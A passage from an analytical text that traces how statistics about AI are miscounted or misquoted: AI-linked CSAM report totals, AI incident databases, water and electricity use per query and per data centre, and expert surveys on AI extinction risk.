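It's hard to say how many of the rest concern AI-made material. The strictest count is 7,000, less than half of one per cent of the 1.5 million. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* uses 182,000, for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, which matches the sum of three rows of the table. Most of these come from the row of 145,000, which was defined in March as covering users who "alter or manipulate" files. The later definition says "engage or alter", which might include someone who uploads an existing image to an AI tool and changes nothing.

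Pfefferkorn made the opposite mistake in January when she concluded that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume". She relied on Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline and had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later NCMEC put the number of those reports at about 400,000. McNulty may have been thinking only of training data, which the other companies rarely reported. Techdirt repeated McNulty's phrase as though it described all AI-generated material, so readers who had learned that the first number was too high could easily end up with an underestimate.

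The original mistake also persists when Amazon's reports are removed. In November 2026, the *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), from Childlight, a child-safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, displayed an 8,411% "rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) traces this to NCMEC's totals of 4,700 and "more than 400,000", and going from 4,700 to exactly 400,000 is an increase of 8,411%. Both totals are rounded, so the four-digit precision is spurious. More seriously, the totals count reports with any connection to AI, and NCMEC can't say what the connection was in half of them. The starting year is also a poor baseline, because NCMEC added the option to flag AI-generated files only in October 2023.

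The word "globally" is less wrong than it looks, since 77% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 involved users outside the United States. Childlight does warn in its text that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, but those who repeated the number left out the warning. The IBTimes UK headline *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) at least kept the words "AI-linked" and "reports".

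### Why a low count doesn't mean little harm

NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This figure counts identified children rather than boxes ticked on reports, and the true number must be higher because identifying a victim takes an investigation.

The checkbox that produced so many false positives also missed most of the real cases. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos from CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the files had marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated. Even if all those marks were correct, the companies had identified only about 7% of the AI-generated files. These figures count files, so they can't be compared with the 7,000 reports, since a single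 report can contain many files.

Other cases never reach a company. Someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer uses no online service that could detect what they make, and a pupil who makes a fake image of a classmate may show it only to friends. Researchers can't use the reporting relation to estimate the number of these cases, because if the share detected is zero, the number of reports will be zero however many incidents there are.

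Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) avoids some of these problems because its analysts examine each item before counting it. Its *AI CSAM Report 2026* counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 that analysts assessed as showing realistic abuse, a small share of everything they handled. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Because the 2024 count was only 13, a few newly discovered sources could account for much of the rise. Still, free video models spread widely in 2025, so a real increase is likely.

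The headline about the next set of IWF figures understated the increase in images found. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that analysts found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% compares six months with twelve, and the monthly rate was 2.8 times the 2025 average.

### When the law changes the count

Reports of child sex trafficking rose even faster than the IWF's image count, and NCMEC explained that a change in the law was the reason. The REPORT Act, which Congress passed in 2024, required online companies to report trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM, and raised the fines for failing to report. Companies filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the new rules.

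If trafficking stayed constant and all the reports were correct, companies in 2023 were reporting only 8% as many cases as they would later report under the Act. The old figure would then be a severe undercount, and NCMEC calls the new one "a more realistic reflection" of how many children are trafficked online. NCMEC is probably right that the old figure was too low, but the new one is harder to interpret. A company that faces fines for reporting too little and no penalty for reporting too much has an incentive to report doubtful cases. The Record describes an allegation that TikTok, which filed 3.6 million reports of all kinds, consistently included incidents unrelated to child exploitation.

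NCMEC's page from September 2025 listed trafficking and AI in the same table, under a headline about a "spike in online crimes". NCMEC attributed the spike in trafficking reports to the Act but gave no such explanation for the AI reports, most of which came from one company's scanner. A reader who took the headline literally would have thought both crimes had increased more than tenfold in a year.

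A company can cite a large number of reports as proof of its vigilance, even when a newspaper cites the same total as proof of danger. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC complained that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions of them lack basic information.

### Counting AI incidents

No one is required to report harms to databases of AI incidents. The databases depend on journalists to cover a harm and on editors or software to find the coverage.

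The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects documented cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Human editors check whether AI was sufficiently involved in each submitted case, which makes the records more reliable but slower to appear. The database's coverage is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

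The other main source is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its software scans news in many languages and groups articles about the same event. It recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326 a month. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025, about an eleventh of the OECD average. Some of the gap comes from what each source includes. The OECD also lists "hazards", which could lead to harm but haven't yet. One of its entries for 2 December 2026 is a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over the use of its product database for training.

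Totals also depend on how hard editors search. A roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) describes 109 entries its editors added between February and April. Many concerned older events, and the roundup's writer had been searching news from the Balkans for cases the database had missed. More Balkan incidents in the database would therefore not mean that AI had become more dangerous there. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for earlier years keep being updated, so the 55% rise could shrink or grow as editors find more cases from either year.

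The OECD's website offers a reassuring comparison: incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". This corrects for the growing number of articles about AI, but not for how much people are exposed to AI. AI news also includes reports of stock prices and product launches, so a stock market boom could lower the incident share without reducing injuries. If editors lost interest in product launches, the share would rise even without more injuries. The title of the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes the data more precisely than most people who quote it do, because it includes the words "reported by the media".

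These databases are better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how often they occur. One well-documented entry is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen, even if editing delays or changes in news coverage affect how many entries are recorded.

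## How units, boundaries and old estimates distort AI's water and electricity figures

Unlike harms from AI, a data centre's use of water and electricity is metered, so its owner can know the totals. But owners publish few of these readings, so other people estimate usage from permits, engineering models and executives' remarks. Their figures for the same activity can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Occasionally this is because someone confused two units, but more often it is because they counted different things or relied on estimates that are years out of date.

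### A thousand times a town's water

In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population. Google's environmental filing said the data centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. The local water agency had put the residents' use in 2019 at 5,097,946.72, which Hao took to be litres. The agency had counted in cubic metres, so she understated the residents' use by a factor of 1,000.

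The blogger Andy Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, spotted the problem by dividing the total by the population. If the unit were litres, each resident would use only 0.16 litres a day, though adults need to drink at least two. If it were cubic metres, each would use 159 litres a day, close to the Chilean average of 180.

In a comment that Masley answered on his blog, Hao replied that the number had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it meant cubic metres, but got no answer. Journalists and organisations who had followed the story then backed the number, so she used it, although a simple division would have been a better check than their agreement.

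In December 2025, Hao (2025) corrected the sentence to say that the data centre could use more water than the residents do, a ratio of 1.045 instead of 1,045. Masley puts the data centre's likely use much lower, at 0.22 times the town's, or 3% of the local water system's.

Hao and Masley still disagree because they use different figures. Hao uses the most water that Google would have been allowed to take. Masley looked at Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which had the same daily limit and used about a fifth of it. He rounded this up to an expected 1 million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day for Cerrillos. To get his 3%, he also replaced the residents' water use with that of the whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people and probably their businesses too.

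| Data centre's use as a share of | Permitted maximum (5.33 billion litres a year) | Masley's expected use (1.39 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerrillos residents' use (5.10 billion) | 105% | 27% |
| Whole water system's use (54.1 billion) | 9.8% | 2.6% |

Masley's published figures don't quite match the right-hand column because he converted 3.8 million litres a day into 1.77 billion a year instead of 1.39 billion, and based the town's share on average use per person across the whole system.

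Hao says she kept the maximum because there is no agreed discount and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48% increase for three data centres in Spain. These are good reasons to publish it, but readers should be told that it is a maximum, and she now writes only that the data centre "could use" this much. Masley's discount, however, is based on a single comparison. Regulators need the maximum to make sure the taps keep running in a heatwave, but an estimate of the effect over a year should use the expected consumption.

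WIRED points out that a request for one building to use more water than all the residents is still "nothing to sneeze at", especially in a country that has had almost 15 years of drought. Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

Numerical errors can also make AI's electricity use look lower than it is. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, about as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in two minutes. ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* gave his figure as 0.034 Wh, a tenth of what he wrote. Few readers would notice, because people don't have a sense of the watt-hours in a query as they do of the water they drink.

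### How many answers to a bottle

The best-known claim about AI and water is that using ChatGPT costs a bottle of it. The claim started with Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. They estimated that a half-litre bottle would cover 20 to 50 questions and answers, and a later version of the paper changed this to 10 to 50 medium-length responses from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Nobody had metered the water. The researchers multiplied an estimate of electricity by two water factors:

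*water per response = electricity × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × generation water per kWh)*

Many data centres remove heat by evaporating water in cooling towers, and most power stations evaporate water too. The first version of the paper assumed 4 Wh per response, 0.5 to 5 litres of cooling water per kWh depending on the weather, 1.8 litres per kWh for generating the electricity, and an overhead factor of 1.2 for running the building. This gives 11 to 28 ml per response, so a bottle covers 18 to 47 responses.

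The researcher's choice of what to count affects the figure even more than the weather does. Water withdrawn is all the water taken from a river or aquifer, while water consumed is the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. Power stations withdraw far more than they consume. With American averages from the later version, estimates for the same 4 Wh response range from half a teaspoon to almost two litres.

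| Water counted | Per response | Responses per half-litre bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed in cooling | 2.2 ml | 227 |
| Consumed in cooling and generation | 16.9 ml | 30 |
| Withdrawn for generation, leaving out hydropower | 205 ml | 2.4 |
| Withdrawn for generation, including hydropower | about 1,800 ml | 0.3 |

Li and colleagues used the second row for their bottle. The last row applies a factor they mention but chose not to use. Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs also counts as consumption, and is one reason the generation factor rose from 1.8 litres per kWh in the first version to 3.14 in the later one. Masley objects that such calculations ignore the rain reservoirs collect.

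The 4 Wh figure is also doubtful. Li and colleagues thought it was conservative, since tests of a model about the size of GPT-3 had found 16 Wh for a medium-sized request. But *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, warns that tests outside commercial services overstate the energy those services use. A busy service uses less energy per request because it processes many requests together. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, cooling and electricity generation would consume about 1.4 ml of water per answer, and the bottle would last for about 350 answers.

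In a more alarming version, one email uses the whole bottle. Fortune's *How much water does AI use?* reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, consumed 519 ml to write 100 words, according to the Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, where Li and most of his co-authors worked. This is a separate estimate for a newer model, not a misquotation of the 2023 paper, but it is 31 times the paper's 16.9 ml. At the paper's average water factors, the email would have needed about 120 Wh of electricity. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, lists 33 figures for a short chat answer, the highest of which is 3.3 Wh. A hot, dry location could explain some of the 519 ml, but hardly all of it.

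Companies tend to choose the boundary that gives the smallest number. Google says the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.26 ml of water, about five drops. *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that this includes on-site cooling but not the water used to generate electricity. Google puts the prompt's electricity at 0.24 Wh, and generating that would consume another 0.75 ml at the American average, making the total about four times Google's figure. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* gives Altman's water figure as 0.000085 gallons, or 0.32 ml. This probably leaves out generation too, because generating the 0.34 Wh he cites would alone consume about 1.1 ml.

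### Withdrawn, consumed and drunk

Boundaries also distort totals. Li and colleagues projected that in 2027 AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Hao's book gave the withdrawal range as the amount AI could "consume", in a passage about drinking water for cooling servers. Server cooling made up only about 2.5% of the projected withdrawals, and nearly all the rest was for power stations. Hao later changed "consume" to "use" and added that the water is also for generating electricity and isn't all fresh.

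Researchers have also mistaken water withdrawals for consumption. Li and colleagues found that AI's withdrawals would equal those of four to six Denmarks or about half the United Kingdom. (Half fits only the bottom of their range; the top would be 78%.) *Expert Assessment* turned this into a comparison with the two countries' yearly "consumption". *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) calls the withdrawals AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues use for consumption.

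Researchers disagree about whether a data centre's water use should include the water used to generate its electricity. Li and colleagues say it should, just as a company's carbon footprint includes emissions from the electricity it buys. Jonathan Koomey, who checked the 1999 claims about the Internet, told WIRED he is increasingly convinced that it should be left out, because people don't usually count it for other industries. He is right about comparisons. Comparing a data centre's cooling and generation water with the water from a golf course's sprinklers uses a wider boundary for the data centre than for the golf course.

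A water figure that counts only a data center's own cooling can be misleading when a company chooses between designs. The company could replace evaporative cooling with electric chillers, which need more power, and report that its water use had dropped, even though some of the water would now evaporate at a power station instead. The town around the data center would still benefit if the power station drew on a different river, which is a good reason to publish the on-site and power station amounts separately.

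### Ten Google searches

Many people have read that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced this to two remarks made 14 years apart. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model "likely cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. He was talking about money, not electricity, and he didn't work for OpenAI. The other remark was in a blog post by Google (2009), which put an average search at 0.0003 kWh, or 0.3 Wh, to rebut an inflated claim that a search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. Multiplying 0.3 Wh by ten gives 3 Wh, an estimate that Alex de Vries published in *Joule* in October 2023.

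Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* found that de Vries also based the same estimate on an analysis of ChatGPT's computing costs, which assumed that a typical answer was about 1,500 words long. The average in a large sample of chatbot conversations was closer to 200. The analysis also assumed older chips, and de Vries assumed that they ran at full power.

Epoch AI, a research group, redid the sum in early 2025 for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model:

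1. An answer of 500 tokens, or about 400 words, takes about 100 trillion calculations, if 100 billion of the model's parameters are active.
2. A chip that can do nearly 1,000 trillion calculations a second, but achieves a tenth of that in practice, needs about one second.
3. With its share of the server and building, the chip draws about 1,050 watts, which over one second is 0.3 Wh.

OpenAI had not published the size of the model, so Epoch AI had to guess it. Epoch AI thought other reasonable assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Altman's 0.34 Wh and Google's 0.24 Wh came out later that year and were close to its central estimate. This is somewhat reassuring, though Hannah Ritchie's *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Sustainability by Numbers, 2025) notes that Altman gave no method. Ritchie had assumed 3 Wh in an earlier article and revised her figure.

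The search figure is even older. When a newspaper columnist claimed in 2019 that one search could power a low-energy bulb for an hour, Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?* used Google's figure to calculate that the bulb would last only 108 seconds, but warned that the figure was already a decade old. *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* (2024) adjusted it for more efficient servers and buildings and got 0.04 Wh, which changes the comparison.

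| Chat answer | Google search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Wh (2023) | 0.3 Wh (2009) | 10 |
| 0.24 to 0.34 Wh (2025) | 0.3 Wh (2009) | about 1 |
| 0.24 to 0.34 Wh (2025) | 0.04 Wh (2024) | 6 to 8.5 |

A writer who updates only the chatbot's figure will conclude that a chat answer now uses no more electricity than a search. Updating both figures shows that the old ratio is roughly right, although the 3 Wh figure is about ten times too high. The 0.04 Wh figure is an extrapolation, so the last row is only a rough guide.

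The old estimate is still in circulation. Of 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues examined in April 2025, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. An NYU article credits a version of it, 2.9 Wh, to the Electric Power Research Institute, which USA Today had credited with the 13% figure in 2000. For *Digging Deeper* (August 2026), Global Footprint Network asked several language models for estimates. The organisation noted that de Vries's figure was about ten times higher and suggested that the newer ones might be biased towards low values. But one would expect a tenfold gap between his estimate and any made since 2025.

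### What a typical answer leaves out

The newer figures are sound for short text answers, but people now use AI for much more than that. Google's figure is a median, meaning that half of the prompts use less. If nine requests use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth request uses 5 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh but the total is 7.7 Wh, more than twice what ten median requests would use. The large request accounts for 65% of the electricity.

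Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI electricity use at Australian universities. In their model, the median request used 0.30 Wh and the mean was 0.80 Wh, with the most demanding 10% of requests using about 60% of the electricity. One visible prompt can also trigger several hidden calls to the AI model. Multiplying the figure for a typical request by the number of prompts therefore missed about 70% of the electricity under present use and 93% in a scenario for 2030. The exact percentages depend on the mix of tasks, which the researchers had to assume.

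The amounts involved are sometimes small. The same study estimated that AI use at a university with 20,000 students took 17.3 MWh of electricity a year, although the plausible range was wide. By Epoch AI's figure for household consumption, that is less than two American homes use. The study's 2030 scenario came to 287 MWh, or about as much as 27 homes use.

The largest requests come from reasoning models, which produce long hidden working before they answer, and from agents, which carry out a task in many steps and call a model at each one. Bahi gives these reference values:

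| Use | Electricity | Range of estimates | Compared with a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16 to 0.99 | 1 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1 to 34 | 14 |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3 to 944 | 360 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60 to 290 | 440 |

The evidence is weaker for reasoning and agents than for ordinary chat. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat agree within a factor of 1.8. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning come from one modelling study. The agent figure is based on a single analyst's own usage logs and assumed amounts of energy per token.

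An agent re-reads the growing record of its work at each step, and *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that this re-reading made up 94.8% of coding agents' tokens. No company discloses how much energy it takes to re-read a token, so the analyst in Bahi's database assumed anywhere from 1% to 25% of the energy for reading it the first time. Agents also hand work to other agents, and the main log recorded only about a tenth of the tokens those other agents used.

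*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured energy use directly and found a higher figure of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, for one programming task on the researchers' own server. The agent had the server to itself, so this probably overstates what a commercial service would use. The chips drew 55% to 59% of the server's power, so a study that metered only the chips would have missed more than 40% of it.

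Company figures don't help much here. Google's covers text prompts, and Altman didn't say what an "average" query was or whether he included training. No company has published measurements for its leading agents. Most figures also don't account for failed tasks. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) tested a model that finished every task but succeeded on only 76% of them, so its energy per finished task was about a quarter lower than its energy per success.

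### Small queries and large totals

Even an accurate per-query figure can't show whether AI's total electricity use is large. Bahi calculates that a billion short answers a day, the number of messages OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in December 2024, would draw about 14 megawatts on average, or about 0.02% of what all data centres draw. But if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, on top of 20 short answers, this use would draw 63 gigawatts, almost as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration, not a forecast.

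Bahi also collects the main estimates of the total, which come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), the research firm Gartner and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh.

| Source and area | Recent use | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, world | 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity | 945 TWh in 2030 |
| Gartner, world | 447 TWh in 2025 | 565 TWh in 2026, over 1,200 TWh in 2030 |
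| Berkeley, United States | 176 TWh in 2023, 4.4% of all electricity | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% |

These totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. Gartner attributes 31% of the 2026 total, about 175 TWh, to servers designed for AI.

De Vries's 2023 paper, the source of the 3 Wh per query figure, also projected that AI would use 85 to 134 TWh worldwide in 2027. Gartner's figure for 2026 is already higher, so that projection looks too low, although the paper's per-query figure is now much too high. Li and colleagues based their 2027 water projection on De Vries's total, so it may be too low as well.

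Efficiency can improve quickly without reducing total use. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. *Energy per Successful Goal* gives a financial example. Uber's price per token halved over a year, but its token use grew by 450%, which would have raised its bill to 2.75 times the original amount.

Estimates of total water use are weaker. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, fewer than a third of data centre operators measure how efficiently they use water, so researchers mostly multiply electricity use by water factors, in litres per kilowatt-hour. Applying Li and colleagues' global factors to Gartner's 565 TWh gives about 0.5 billion cubic metres of water consumed in cooling in 2026 and another 1.8 billion in generating the electricity. This rough calculation covers all data centres and applies an American average for generation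 to the whole world. Li and colleagues use the Berkeley report to derive up to about 2 billion cubic metres in 2028 for AI in the United States alone, several times their projection for the whole world for 2027.

### One county and one aquifer

A litre of water matters more in a desert than beside a large lake, so even a perfectly accurate world total would not show who might run short. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites a study that weighted data centres' water use by local scarcity. The American West and Southwest had about 20% of the country's servers but accounted for about 70% of the weighted total.

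A data centre's share of local water use also depends on the size of the area measured. Masley cites an estimate that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, would use 905 million gallons in 2025. That is 0.12% of the county's water, while golf courses use 3.8%. But he also quotes a passage from Hao's book saying that Microsoft's data centres in Iowa used 6% of one water district's supply in a single month. Masley says he has found nowhere in America where a data centre's normal operation has caused problems with access to water. A county average could easily hide a problem in one district, though, and outsiders can't always check. WIRED reports that a city in Oregon fought a newspaper for months to keep Google's local water use secret.

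Fengqi You, an energy researcher at Cornell University, told WIRED that data centres' water use is not a nationwide crisis in the near term but would be "a big problem" in places already short of water. Koomey agreed that people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computers, but said nobody can rule out a problem without looking at the particular site.

### Why the 1999 forecast doesn't settle the matter

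Mills's 1999 forecast that computers would soon take half of America's electricity was badly wrong because its inputs were already wrong when he chose them. Analysts now start from server shipments and data from the buildings that house the servers. They can still be wrong about the future, but a critic who wants to dismiss their projections would have to find a fault in these inputs rather than point to Mills's mistake.

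The recent record also differs, with data centres' share of American electricity roughly doubling since 2010, from about 2% to 4.4% in 2023. Even the top of Berkeley's range, 12% in 2028, would leave 88% for everything else, so homes and factories wouldn't have to cut back as the old forecast required. Koomey, who did much to discredit the 1999 figures, co-wrote the Berkeley report. Its highest figure for 2028 is nearly twice its lowest, so quoting only one of them leaves out most of the forecast.

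## How expert surveys, safety tests and job-exposure scores are misread as risks

Forecasts of electricity use depend on assumptions about how many servers companies will buy. Other well-known figures about AI also depend on certain conditions, which people often leave out when they repeat the figures. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two technology critics asked readers of the New York Times to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash. They based the comparison, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), on a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers". They wrote that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

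### Half of which researchers?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, organised the survey. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

AI Impacts asked these researchers to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 people who answered, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. The median probability for that outcome was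 5%, and a quarter of respondents gave it 0%.

AI Impacts asked smaller random groups two further questions that dealt with extinction more directly. One group of 149 people gave a median of 5% for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group of 162 gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. According to Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, 81 of the 162 answered 10% or more.

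Harari and his co-authors therefore seem to have combined the number of people in the whole survey with the result of a question only 162 of them answered. They kept the words about disempowerment, but Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, left them out in Time magazine. Sundin quotes him as writing that "half of AI researchers" gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, correctly matches the 48% to the "extremely bad" outcome but gives the sample as 738 conference "attendees". AI Impacts had invited authors rather than attendees, and only 559 people answered that question.

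AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 2,778 people responded, 15% of those whose email addresses worked.

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
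| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The share giving at least a 10% chance ranges from 38% to 51% depending on the wording, so "half" fits only the top of the range. The often-quoted 48% had dropped to 38% by the time AI Impacts asked the same question again. The third row is also strange, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the same gap between the medians appeared in both years. The wording probably matters, because a specific story can seem more plausible than a general one.

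Medians are also misread. Semafor's headline *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* presents the median answer as a shared conclusion. But 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and many put it much higher or at zero. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against another misreading, that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

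### The people who didn't answer

AI Impacts shows each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, so most of the 4,271 participants never saw the one about loss of control. Over 90% of those who see a question answer it. Sundin objects that the loss-of-control question had a response rate of only 4%, but he gets that figure by dividing its 162 answers by all 4,271 participants.

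Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* makes a related complaint, that 81 people can't represent half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. But a random sample of 162 people would give a result of 50% a margin of error of about eight percentage points, however large the field is. The bigger problem is that five out of six people invited didn't reply, and they may have had different views.

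Only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finished it, and 179 of the 738 also gave no answer to the question with five outcomes. The reported 48% who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance would have been 36% if all 179 had put it below 10%, and 61% if they had all put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* plays down this problem by saying that 95% of participants reached the end, but that figure is from the 2023 survey.

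For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts has better evidence that worried researchers didn't distort the result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered everyone $50, which attracted people with no special interest in the topic. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about that impact still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher risk estimates, so more replies from them would have raised the result. Women were also less likely to respond, but they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad.

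This makes it very unlikely that a few committed activists produced the 5% median, but people who find such questions silly may still have been less likely to respond. Suppose that researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. The true share of such researchers would then be 23% instead of 38%. Even if they were three times as likely to respond, it would still be 17%, or about one in six. So "half of AI researchers" could be far too high.

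Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes researchers who chose not to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored the invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people, and noted that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. Dietterich's case is harder to dismiss, but only about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything.

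Dietterich also objected that the survey told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Anyone quoting the 38% or the 48% should mention it. But the assumption can't be what made respondents worried, because the extinction questions did not include it and produced higher shares.

Other effects of wording are more troubling. Grace and her co-authors cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that this is a single surprising result, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject estimate similar or somewhat higher risks. But its own respondents were inconsistent too. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047,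 but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in its FAQ that the results would come soon, but they do not seem to have been published. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from a team at University College London, reports a larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge, puts that survey's response rate at 4%.

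Karanam, a member of the London team, summarised the results in an article headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. He was relying on answers about what worried researchers most, but people can worry most about one thing and still be concerned about another. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario, yet many respondents also gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

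Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. These figures do not estimate risk. They also cannot establish a trend, because AI Impacts asked a different question, namely which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

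Even a careful organisation can misreport its own survey. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict how other panellists would describe AI progress in 2030, but its report presented the answers as probabilities. The institute changed the text after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel. In the revised text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that progress most closely matches the "rapid" scenario. The 23% is a prediction about the panel's opinions, not the probability of rapid progress.

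### Why an opinion isn't a crash rate

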